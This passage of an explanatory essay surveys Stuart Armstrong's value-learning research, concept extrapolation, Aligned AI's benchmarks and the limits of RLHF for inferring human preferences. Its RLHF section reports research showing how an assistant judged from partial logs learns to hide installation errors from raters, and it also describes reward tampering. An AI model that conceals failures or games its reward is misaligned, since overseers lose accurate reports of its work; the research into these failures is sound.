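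The same paper argues that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both. Suppose Alice can't decide between life as a nurse and life as a musician. If the two were equally valuable to her, a slightly better salary for the nurse would settle the matter, but in cases like this it often doesn't. Armstrong's formula would still give each life a score, and the machine would treat even a tiny difference as a reason to push her towards one of them.

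Armstrong could grant all of this and still defend a utility function as his target, since he claims only that preferences without one are unstable. A familiar argument supports this claim. Alice can't rank music against either nursing job, so she would be willing to give up the better-paid nursing job for music, and then music for the original, lower-paid nursing job. She would end up worse off than she began, even though each swap seemed fine to her.

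However, she can avoid this without ranking nursing against music. She only has to refuse any swap that leaves her with something worse than an option she has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also disputes that people or machines ought to maximise expected utility. If an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid such losses, Armstrong's case for ranking them becomes much weaker, though a utility function still has the advantage of being easy to transfer.

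A commenter on the agenda raised a more practical difficulty. Suppose we want a robot that lets people correct it, and we have a test that scores how correctable a decision-making method is. A utility function scores states of the world instead, so to use the test we have to translate between the two, and each translation can introduce errors. The commenter was not convinced that utility functions were the right kind of object, but agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary and that a utility function might be its result. They also suspected that tying goals to the state of the world might be essential for keeping those goals stable.

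Another reader asked which possible states $U_H$ would take as inputs, whether these included the machine's own internal state, and how well human preferences would translate into any list of states simple enough to write down. The function needs a definite list, which Armstrong takes as given in his formulas.

The critic in *Some Comments* thought Armstrong's outline had too many hand-designed parts, and compared it to designing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. In image recognition, researchers spent years building systems from hand-designed features, and then large networks with few such features did better. A large network might likewise learn to combine preferences without separate steps for grouping, normalising and adjusting weights.

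Such a network would still need examples of good and bad combinations to learn from. Another participant in the discussion argued that this was an ordinary problem of generalisation, which the machine could address by finding cases where plausible readings of people's values conflict and asking people about them. The critic replied that people give contradictory and poorly considered answers about situations far from their experience, so copying those answers would not be good enough. Armstrong's hand-designed steps are an attempt to specify how to treat such answers, and a network that replaced the steps would have to learn this from another source.

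## Later work by Armstrong and others on the same problem

The 2019 agenda relied on ordinary machine learning for one of its hardest steps, extending a preference from familiar cases to all possible worlds. From 2020, Armstrong worked mainly on that step, and he called the underlying problem model splintering. A model splinters when the concepts that define a goal no longer fit the world, either because the world has changed or because someone has learned more about it.

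### How a goal loses its meaning

In physics, for example, the ideal gas law predicts that a mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin has a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres. The more accurate van der Waals equation also depends on the kind of molecule, so one situation in the old model becomes many in the new one. The predicted pressure is roughly 22 atmospheres for carbon dioxide and 25 for helium.

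The same thing can happen to a person's commitments. Armstrong's slides for *"Generalised" models* mention a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These loyalties were compatible while Yugoslavia existed. When the country broke up, such a person had to decide which mattered most, and their earlier words and actions might not have settled the question.

Some concepts have one obvious successor. Energy meant something slightly different after relativity, but physicists could see how the new concept continued the old one. Other concepts have several successors, and Armstrong gave temperature as an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, another episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. Its successors include a quantity in physics, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. Someone who had promised to keep a room at a good temperature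 would have to know which of these was meant.

In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of features (such as pressure, volume and temperature), the environments it covers, and a probability distribution over the values of the features. To compare an old model with a new one, we translate the features of one into those of the other and check whether the probabilities agree. If they agree exactly, the new model only adds detail; otherwise it corrects mistakes in the old one, and a goal stated in the old terms may need repair.

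Armstrong expressed these translations in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. He told AXRP that he mostly wanted to be sure any change of concepts could be described in one framework. He was not sure the framework was useful for anything else, because it is so general that one can easily construct examples where extending a goal succeeds and others where it fails.

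The more important change from 2019 was that Armstrong no longer aimed for something like $U_H$, which had to score every possible course of events. He now argued that researchers should study the step from one imperfect model to the next, rather than approximate an ideal. Nobody has a complete moral theory that a machine could follow, but people can often recognise a sensible extension of the values they already have. They also don't need to settle questions that never arise, such as how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody creates one. And an idealised reasoner that considers every possible theory of physics would move from classical to quantum mechanics by shifting its probabilities, as it does after any observation, so nothing would single out this change as a time to check its goals.

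One reader objected that Armstrong was combining two different problems. A program trained to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs will probably misclassify a white cat, but its model hasn't changed. The white cat is outside the training data, whereas in the gas example the scientist changed the model. The reader thought this mattered for prevention, since one can control the environment in some cases and redesign the learning system in others. Armstrong was more interested in what a machine could do once it detected a possible problem, and the remedies at that stage may well be the same.

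### Lions and huskies

Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define it as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. A collection of posts with the same title includes cases as extreme as defining human beings in terms of quantum fields.

The standard example is a program trained to distinguish lions from huskies. In every training image, the lions are in the desert and the huskies are in the snow. A classifier that uses the animal to decide gets every image right, but so does one that uses only the ground. The two classifiers give different answers when shown a husky in the desert.

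Ordinary training produces a single classifier, and whether it relies on the animal or the sand depends on which the network learns more easily. Holding back some of the images as a test doesn't help if they contain the same coincidence. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman retell an apocryphal story in which the Pentagon photographed forests with and without tanks, and put half the pictures in a vault for testing. The weather in the photographs with tanks differed from the weather in those without, so a program could pass the test by recognising the weather.

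According to *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, the plan has two steps. The machine keeps all the ways of extending its training data that are consistent with that data, then picks a safe one. In the example, it would keep both the animal classifier and the ground classifier until it had a reason to choose between them.

Unlabelled images can help it find these candidates. Suppose it has 1,000 of them, and 200 show an animal on the wrong background. We can train two classifiers to be right on all the labelled images but disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. A classifier for animals and a classifier for backgrounds would agree on 800 and disagree on 200. But two classifiers can also disagree because one gives arbitrary answers, so the method needs some way to favour differences that correspond to real features.

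It isn't obvious what counts as a real feature. Armstrong's example on the podcast was an image of one handwritten zero above another, labelled "zero", and an image of a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could use hundreds, since the upper-left curve of either zero is enough to tell the images apart. Seeing many unlabelled images of a zero above a one would give the program reason to treat the top and bottom digits separately, while seeing digits whose left and right halves don't match would give it reason to divide the images differently. Armstrong considered it a real insight from the experiments that the unlabelled data, or the machine's wider knowledge of the world, determine which features should be treated as separate.

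### Choosing among the candidates

A person could tell the machine whether it should be sorting animals or backgrounds. Armstrong called this a stopgap for current systems, though many people thought he was relying on it. He thought it was harder to get the right goal onto the machine's list of candidates at all. If we train a machine on videos of happy people, the explanation that fits best is that we want videos of happy people, and a machine that adopted it might fill the universe with such videos. Armstrong said that most of the problem is already solved if the machine is undecided between those videos and actual happy people.

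He strongly believed, but had not proved, that the good candidate would not be hard to find, because any decent model of the world contains people who are sometimes happy. He thought the videos would be far easier to fit to human happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, designers could define happiness by pointing at examples, which would solve part of the symbol grounding problem.

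When nobody can say which candidate is right, the machine can compromise. Suppose a unit of resources buys either 1,000 happy videos or one happy person. A machine that adds up the two scores will spend everything on videos. Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the scores instead. If the machine spends a fraction $x$ on videos, it then maximises

$$\log(1000x) + \log(1-x)$$

The factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, so the best choice is $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Half the resources then go to real people and the other half is wasted. With ten equally weighted candidates, each needing its own resources, the right one would get a tenth. That may be acceptable if the future is as rich as Armstrong expects, but the share shrinks with each added candidate, so the machine can't just keep every one that fits the data.

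The compromise also fails when candidate preferences directly oppose each other. Filan asked about a machine that knows he wants a high bank balance. He might always want it high, or he might want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both possibilities fit everything he has done so far, but they require opposite balances once the blockchain reaches that length.

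Armstrong compared this to "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue, yet nobody expects them to turn blue. He said we should dismiss sudden reversals of value in the same way unless there is evidence for them.

Filan pressed Armstrong on how to write this into a program. Armstrong suggested that strange candidates would cancel out. If one candidate sets the value of human life tomorrow at zero and another sets it at twice today's value, their average is today's value. But a candidate that reverses the value needs another that triples it, and somebody has to decide that the two are equally plausible. Without that decision, averaging today's value with its opposite gives zero, and the machine becomes indifferent to every outcome.

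Armstrong then mentioned simplicity but didn't want to rely on it too much. He also pointed out that other human values don't reverse for no reason, and that people would say they don't want theirs to. He acknowledged that this last point needs an assumption linking what people say to what they value, since he had co-written the paper on that problem.

The theorem still applies to concept extrapolation, but the new problem is easier in one respect. In the lion example, the labels are correct and the machine only has to work out what they mean, whereas Alice's visits to the doughnut shop don't come with correct labels. A machine that treated each visit as a correct example of what she wants could generate many candidate preferences (sweet food, the nearest food, food from shops with bright signs) and keep them distinct, but they could all be wrong. Concept extrapolation helps once someone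 has decided which of her actions to learn from.

### Aligned AI and its tests

In February 2022 Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman launched a company, Aligned AI, to develop the idea. The EA Forum describes it as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. The next month, Armstrong answered questions on the forum and repeated the company's claim that solving value extrapolation (extending the concepts that values depend on) was "necessary and almost sufficient" for aligning AI.

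The company's first public test was an image benchmark called HappyFaces. In the training images, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have the word "sad". The program then receives images in which the word and the expression don't match. It has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without being told that these are the two features.

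The test is a small model of a machine that learns to tamper with its own reward. If a machine gets a reward for images labelled "happy" and later learns to edit text, it can write "happy" on pictures of miserable people. A machine that had kept the written word and the facial expression as separate features would at least distinguish this from making people smile.

Aligned AI designed the benchmark and measured its own method on it, then challenged others to do better. Passing the benchmark is evidence that standard training methods can separate two features that always occur together in the labelled data, which Armstrong said had not been clear beforehand. It is weak evidence about human values, because people had already decided that there were two features worth separating, and each was visible in the image. Armstrong agreed that success with images would be no reason to trust the method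 on a powerful machine. He wanted the experiments to help build a theory that he would rely on instead.

CoinRun is a somewhat harder test because the program has to act. It is a simple platform game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin at the far right of each level. Programs trained on it usually learn to go right, and they run past the coin if someone moves it. Aligned AI later said in a press release that it was the first to surpass the benchmark, by teaching a program to "think" in human-like concepts.

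This is the company's own claim. A success rate on this game is also easy to misread, because a program that always runs to the right will hit some of the moved coins by accident. The relevant comparison is with such a program on the same levels, ideally made by another group.

People at the company also pursued Armstrong's earlier interest in machines that change their users. A March 2023 article by Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and Ashton, listed on the OECD's *Stuart Armstrong* page, argued that the EU's AI Act needed to address manipulation because algorithms sometimes alter people's preferences.

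### Value generalisation in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI published work on a narrower problem, using one language model to screen prompts designed to make another misbehave. In 2026 he returned to the larger project, which he now called value generalisation. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) sets out a plan for a research programme or company to pursue it. The plan builds on concept extrapolation and Aligned AI's research, and Armstrong was looking for people and money to carry it out.

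The programme has three stages. First, a machine would recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters for its values, and stop there. This is harder than recognising novelty alone, because almost every situation is new in some respect. Next, it would work out which values and concepts apply, so that it could ask a person a useful question. Eventually, it would extend the values correctly with less and less help.

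Armstrong thinks current language models are good at discussing concepts but bad at noticing that they have the wrong ones. He illustrated this with the story of Plato, who supposedly defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who replied by producing a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, but called the creature a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" held by the neck. The model concluded that the fellow was human. It mentioned Plato and the chicken but didn't consider that the fellow might be a chicken.

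This is a single prompt, and Armstrong wrote it to mislead. Many people reading it would probably imagine a man too. A commenter objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong replied that better descriptions would fix this case but that descriptions will always fail somewhere, as they still do for self-driving cars.

He also wants a machine's moral concepts to improve as its knowledge does. In his design, the machine has one concept of human beings as things that matter and another of them as things that help explain the world, and its learning keeps the two connected. He imagines a fraudster who tells such a machine that it is only polishing business emails. Unless the fraudster keeps it ignorant, the machine learns that the emails are going to real people who will lose money, and it refuses to continue.

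All of this depends on the connection holding, and Armstrong has not published an algorithm that would guarantee it. He accepts that the research is dangerous, because a method for extending moral concepts would also extend other concepts and so make machines more capable. He argues for doing it early, while machines are weaker, and for keeping the results private, which is one reason he prefers a company. This secrecy makes the claims hard for outsiders to assess. Armstrong proposes to use public benchmarks, but warns that programs can pass them for the wrong reasons. For example, the company's algorithm separated tanks from dark skies, but a large image model might do the same just because it was trained on enough pictures of tanks.

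This work continues the part of the 2019 agenda that extends preferences to unfamiliar situations. It drops most of the rest, including one-step hypotheticals, weights for partial preferences and the attempt to read judgements from a person's mental models. In 2022 a reader told Armstrong that neuroscientists could separate liking, wanting and learning in experiments on mice, and that alignment research had no way to incorporate such findings. Armstrong replied that he hoped a machine could learn such subtleties from observations or published papers. In 2019, by contrast, he had wanted to specify in advance which mental events count as preferences.

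Armstrong still counts meta-preferences as one consideration among several. He told Filan that a machine might choose between candidates by minimising a kind of energy, much as in the 2019 formula for combining preferences. The energy would be lower for candidates that were simple, did not reverse without reason and fitted people's estimated meta-preferences. He had not decided whether to extend ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or the other way round.

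### Others who tried to construct preferences

A few people kept working on Armstrong's question of how to get from a human being to a set of preferences. Charlie Steiner, who wrote the sympathetic critique of the 2019 agenda, built on that agenda most directly. His posts on "Reducing Goodhart" begin with a puzzle about Goodhart's law. The danger is usually described as a gap between the measure a machine maximises and what people truly value, but if people have no single set of true values, it is unclear what the measure would differ from.

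Steiner proposed comparing different reasonable models of a person with one another. In ordinary life, a model of Alice as a planner with a weakness for doughnuts and a model of her as a collection of habits will often lead to similar recommendations. But a machine that optimises hard for the values in one model may reach situations that are terrible by the values in the others. Steiner wanted to avoid this disagreement, and he wanted people's own views about how a machine should model them to affect the choice of models. His approach abandons the single function $U_H$ as a standard. It still needs an initial list of reasonable models, and by Theorem 1 nobody can draw up that list from behaviour alone.

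As its title indicates, Joel Saarinen's *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) starts from the premise, shared by Armstrong and Steiner, that value learning has no ground truth. Researchers therefore cannot use the usual test of a learning method, which is to compare the inferred rewards with true rewards that they chose themselves.

June Ku developed her formal metaethics independently, from the philosophy of mind and language. In 2019 she published a definition of an ethical goal function precise enough to write as a program. Nobody could run the program on a real person, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including people's brains. For each brain, it searches for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, describes its behaviour compactly and makes the person appear as reasonable as possible. It then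 determines what the person's mental states refer to, starting from sensory experience. Finally, it identifies the standards people use to decide what to value and works out what those standards imply.

Ku's proposal answers the theorem more directly than concept extrapolation does. Matching the causal structure of the brain rules out explanations that reproduce behaviour in some other way, such as a planner that ignores its rewards. The requirement to interpret people as reasonable is Davidson's principle of charity, which Ku made part of a formal definition. This requirement is therefore a normative assumption, and a different measure of reasonableness could give a different answer about Alice. Her method also needs much more information about the brain than Armstrong's hypothetical scanner would need to supply, since he was looking only for particular judgements.

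Gordon Worley had been trying to define human values formally before Armstrong published the agenda. Worley's 2020 agenda starts from valence, meaning how good or bad something feels, as the common quantity behind people's preferences. This is closer to Sotala's definition than to Armstrong's. An advantage of using valence is that feelings can be compared even when a person has never thought about two options together. Like Sotala's definition, it works less well for judgements that carry little feeling.

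### Inferring values from other values

The most developed recent proposal, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), addresses the same step as Armstrong's later work. De Font-Reaulx also calls the problem value generalisation, but extends a theory from cognitive science about how people work out each other's beliefs and desires instead of using Armstrong's partial preferences.

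Most people have never shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. De Font-Reaulx is nevertheless confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want one there tonight. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. In the same way, a machine could infer how people would feel about a catastrophe that has never happened.

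In his formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$\mathrm{Impact}(o, x)$ is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if o doesn't happen, using the person's own probabilities. His example is a woman called Miriam who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The impact is then −2 − (−10) = 8. If the needle itself is worth −1 to her, vaccination is worth 7 overall. If she thought she was immune to flu, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to accept the needle.

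An ordinary utility function would assign vaccination a value of 7 without showing why. An IRL system that observed Miriam at the clinic might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and keep offering her vaccines after flu had disappeared. This is a good argument for representing preferences with more structure than the single number that Armstrong's 2019 procedure finally produces. The procedure does use some of this structure earlier, when it corrects for false beliefs.

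If we know that Miriam doesn't want flu and what she believes about vaccines, we can predict that she will want to be vaccinated. It is harder to infer her deeper values from her vaccination, because her employer may require it or she may want to protect her father. Prior knowledge of people makes some of these explanations more likely than others, but that knowledge then supplies the assumptions needed to infer her values.

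De Font-Reaulx claims that this instrumental structure makes human values predictable, and cites a large body of neuroscience in support. This is probably true of many values. But the formula starts from the intrinsic values $r$, and Alice's case depends on whether the pleasure of a doughnut or the satisfaction of keeping to her plan should count among them. The formula also assumes that people's values follow correctly from their beliefs and more basic values, so a machine using it would need a separate account of the values people hold by habit or mistake.

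He leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless. The formula can calculate both what this person wants now and what they would want if they knew the facts, but it does not determine which the machine should act on. Armstrong's 2019 procedure would correct the belief because he chose to include a rule for doing so.

In January 2026, Gunnar Zarncke published *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* on LessWrong. The title refers to a restriction on the form that values can take. Such a restriction could rule out many candidate reward functions, but it would not be enough by itself, because the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero for everything, would also satisfy it.

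## Human feedback and language models as a source of the missing assumptions

While Armstrong was working on his procedure, the companies that build language models adopted a much simpler way to find out what people want. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe it as the dominant way of aligning language models with human values. The theorem still applies to RLHF, because RLHF assumes a planner. But RLHF also helped to produce models that can discuss people's wants and mistakes fluently, and Armstrong came to think that such models could supply the assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour.

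### The planner inside a reward model

In RLHF, the raters' comparisons train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

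Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives noisy rationality for two options, with $\beta$ set to 1. For example, an answer that scores 3 points higher than the other wins 95 per cent of comparisons. So training the reward model means assuming a planner for the raters, in which they choose the better answer apart from random errors.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that, given this assumption, the exact difference in total reward between two courses of events can be calculated from how often raters prefer one to the other. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine every total up to an added constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. Without the assumption, they do not determine the rewards, because a negative $\beta$ would fit the same data with every preference reversed. The paper cites Armstrong and Mindermann's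 theorem, which applies here because a rater's verdict is also a human action.

Real raters also depart from the formula in ways that show up in the data. Their preferences may form loops, as Alice's did about dinner, and they disagree with one another. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, and each rater compares only one pair. Raters then split evenly on every pair, as they would if half ranked the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. In the first population B is everyone's second choice, while in the second it is the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the rest. The reward model gives all three answers the same score in both cases. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which reports a general result of this kind, telling such populations apart requires rankings of three or more answers.

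### Raters who cannot see what happened

Lang and colleagues study raters who are noisily rational but see only part of what a system did. In their example, an assistant installs software on someone's computer, and the rater judges its work from a log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log shows nothing, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried the installation or tried it, failed and hid the failure.

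For illustration, suppose a working installation is worth 2 to the user and no installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −1 if the user sees the error message and −2 if the message is hidden, because a hidden fault is harder to repair. The installation works half the time. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so the rater values a silent log at −0.2.

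| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |

Training on these judgements teaches the assistant to hide its errors. With these numbers, it would stop only if raters thought that a silent log meant a hidden failure at least half the time. A rater who knew that the assistant always tried the installation and always hid errors would not be fooled, but raters usually don't know the policy they are judging.

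Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem, overjustification, where the system sacrifices real performance to look good. One of their examples is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the raters see depends only on what happened, then (leaving aside ties) any policy from training that is worse than the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

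An engineer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the right answer. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The engineer can learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the raters' comparisons, so a reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors may fit all the feedback.

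### Raters who are unsure or biased in the same direction

Another doubt is whether raters have preferences about the answers at all. Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets of scores out of 100, using cases where the same person had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 20 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

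One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM with identical material. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real attitude to report, and that in 14 the rater had made up a preference on the spot. Because all 44 pairs were inconsistent, these figures do not show that most feedback is empty. They accept that many comparisons, such as between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably do reflect stable preferences.

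Random inconsistency would matter little, because it averages out. But in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, since a rater who gives everything 100 counts as perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

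Researchers can find inconsistency by asking a rater the same question twice, but a bias that the rater applies every time is harder to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that some raters take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting, and that these raters pass every test of consistency. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raters may favour longer answers because they look more helpful, or confident answers that are wrong. A reward model trained on such choices will predict further choices well but misjudge how good the answers are, as happens to an observer who assumes that Alice plans perfectly.

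Hiring more raters doesn't remove a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this for raters who are distressed while they work. Suppose a tenth of the raters are upset and score soothing answers 1 point too high. The average score of those answers is then 0.1 too high, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. Training the language model to maximise the score can turn this small advantage into a habit of giving soothing answers. The paper's own calculations also use illustrative numbers, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

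### Armstrong's premise about theory of mind

People instinctively attribute wants and beliefs to one another, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, but they find it very hard to explain how they do it. Armstrong concluded in his 2019 agenda that giving this ability to a machine would also be very hard, and that somebody would have to do it deliberately. One reader replied that the same reasoning applies to recognising cats in pictures, where general learning methods beat anything designed specially for cats. Armstrong accepted that such methods might work for theory of mind if they had the right data, but said they would not settle undefined preferences.

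Text contains a lot of data about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Novels explain why characters act against their own interests, and people who write to advice columns describe what they did, what they wanted and where they think they went wrong. By early 2023 Armstrong had revised his view in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*.

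Armstrong was responding to Stuart Russell, who had questioned whether the theorem mattered in practice. Russell gave the example of a game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, where it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but said that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and failed. An observer can tell the two cases apart only by knowing something about prize money and children, which cannot be learned from the moves.

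Armstrong then described a weak queen move to the language model GPT-3 and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was \$700,000, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was a daughter he was trying to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong concluded that the theorem was still true, but that language models had learned people's normative assumptions from text and could use them to infer goals from behaviour.

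### How well language models infer what people want

A few prompts with obvious answers are weak evidence, and larger studies have had more mixed results. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on two kinds of task.

In one experiment, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, such as \$5 for certain or an even chance of \$10. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with people's real choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. In the other, the models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet. For example, taking sweet X when the alternative was both A and B is better evidence of liking X than taking it when nothing else was on offer. Liu and colleagues compared the models' ranking with a ranking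 by people, then repeated the task with electric shocks in place of sweets. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's predictions of people's gambles, and always taking the higher expected value | 0.94 |
| People's actual gambles, and always taking the higher expected value | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions, and people's actual gambles | 0.61 |
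| GPT-4o's inferences about liking sweets, and people's inferences | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o's inferences about disliking shocks, and people's inferences | 0.87 |

GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, but was worse at predicting what people choose. Liu and colleagues explain this with a finding from psychology that people also overestimate how rational others are. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

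This supports Armstrong's claim that language models absorb human assumptions about what people want. It also shows that those assumptions can be wrong, because a model that agrees with human judges will share their mistakes about how people behave. The choosers in the second task had no known preferences to check the inferences against, so the 0.97 measures agreement with other observers, not accuracy.

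The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes research that found a similar tendency in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a different task. The models played a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all pick 0. People usually pick higher numbers, and the models expected them to reason further than they do.

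Models can also infer preferences where there are none. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. The larger number is enough to explain the choice, but in every response the researchers reviewed, ChatGPT-4o inferred that people preferred the first currency. The models then favoured that currency themselves, almost as strongly as when people did prefer it.

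Language models do better when they can ask questions or when the goal is simple. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models could generally discover a user's hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varied a lot between tasks. Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers had given it definite preferences. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) gave models and people incomplete requests in a small grid world, such as a request for a red key when there were several. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o was about 9 per cent more successful than the human participants at choosing feasible actions. In both tests someone had a clear goal and was trying to communicate it, which removes most of the difficulty in Alice's case.

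*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to supply only the starting assumptions. The model reads a description of a person and estimates how much weight they give to things like price or travel time. A standard formula for noisily rational choice then corrects these estimates as the person makes real choices. On seven datasets covering transport, cars, consumer goods and finance, asking the language model to predict the choices directly was never significantly better than this method and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

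This is close to what Armstrong suggested, and it seems to work. But the formula would still count Alice's regular doughnuts as a preference.

### Speech is also behaviour

These results do not contradict Theorem 1, which applies to what people write as much as to any other behaviour. Researchers who infer preferences from speech still have to assume a planner for it, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that some have extended noisy rationality to speech.

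Suppose everyone in Alice's town loves doughnuts and eats them, but calls each one a lapse because it is polite to sound self-controlled. A language model trained on the town's writing would learn to call doughnuts lapses. In another town, where people really regret their doughnuts, everyone might write exactly the same things, and the resulting model would be the same. To use either model to infer what people want, we have to assume that when people call something a lapse, it usually is one.

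We all make this assumption, and it is probably right most of the time, but a model can learn to predict text without it. A model trained only for prediction must be able to continue a story with a lie, a joke or a bad guess, since people write all of these. Armstrong supplied the assumption himself when he read GPT-3's reply as an answer about Kasparov's goals, and not just as a likely next paragraph.

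Feedback training builds the missing assumptions into the model. One commenter tried Armstrong's prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version trained with human feedback gave the same sensible answers that Armstrong had reported, while the original produced "a huge range of creative but unhelpful" replies. The test was informal, and the commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed the details of the training. But the result fits how RLHF works, since raters reward answers that take the question seriously and interpret people the way the raters would.

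The missing assumption therefore comes partly from the raters. Developers interpret the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that raters tend to choose what is better. This is still an assumption about how people choose, but it is more plausible that people judge other people's lapses well than that they never lapse themselves. A rater who reads about Alice, for example, does not face the temptation of standing hungry outside a doughnut shop. This advantage disappears where raters share the bias they are judging or can't see what happened.

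The Kasparov prompts also fit Armstrong's suggestion that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only a brief instruction.

One commenter disagreed that the missing information is normative. They argued that an observer could use facts about how people evolved, since natural selection should have produced creatures whose rewards relate to reproduction and who reason efficiently in their environment. Such facts might well make some planners more likely than others. But an observer couldn't use them to tell whether Alice wants to act on her taste for sugar, even though evolution easily explains that taste.

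### Understanding values and acting on them

A machine can predict what people would call good and still do something else. In 2023, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* claimed that one part of the alignment problem, specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is by human standards, had turned out to be easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had illustrated the difficulty with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so by throwing her out. GPT-4 would recognise that this is not what the person meant. The post argues that developers could ask a successor of GPT-4 whether each outcome is good, and use the answers as a human value function about as reliable as an average person.

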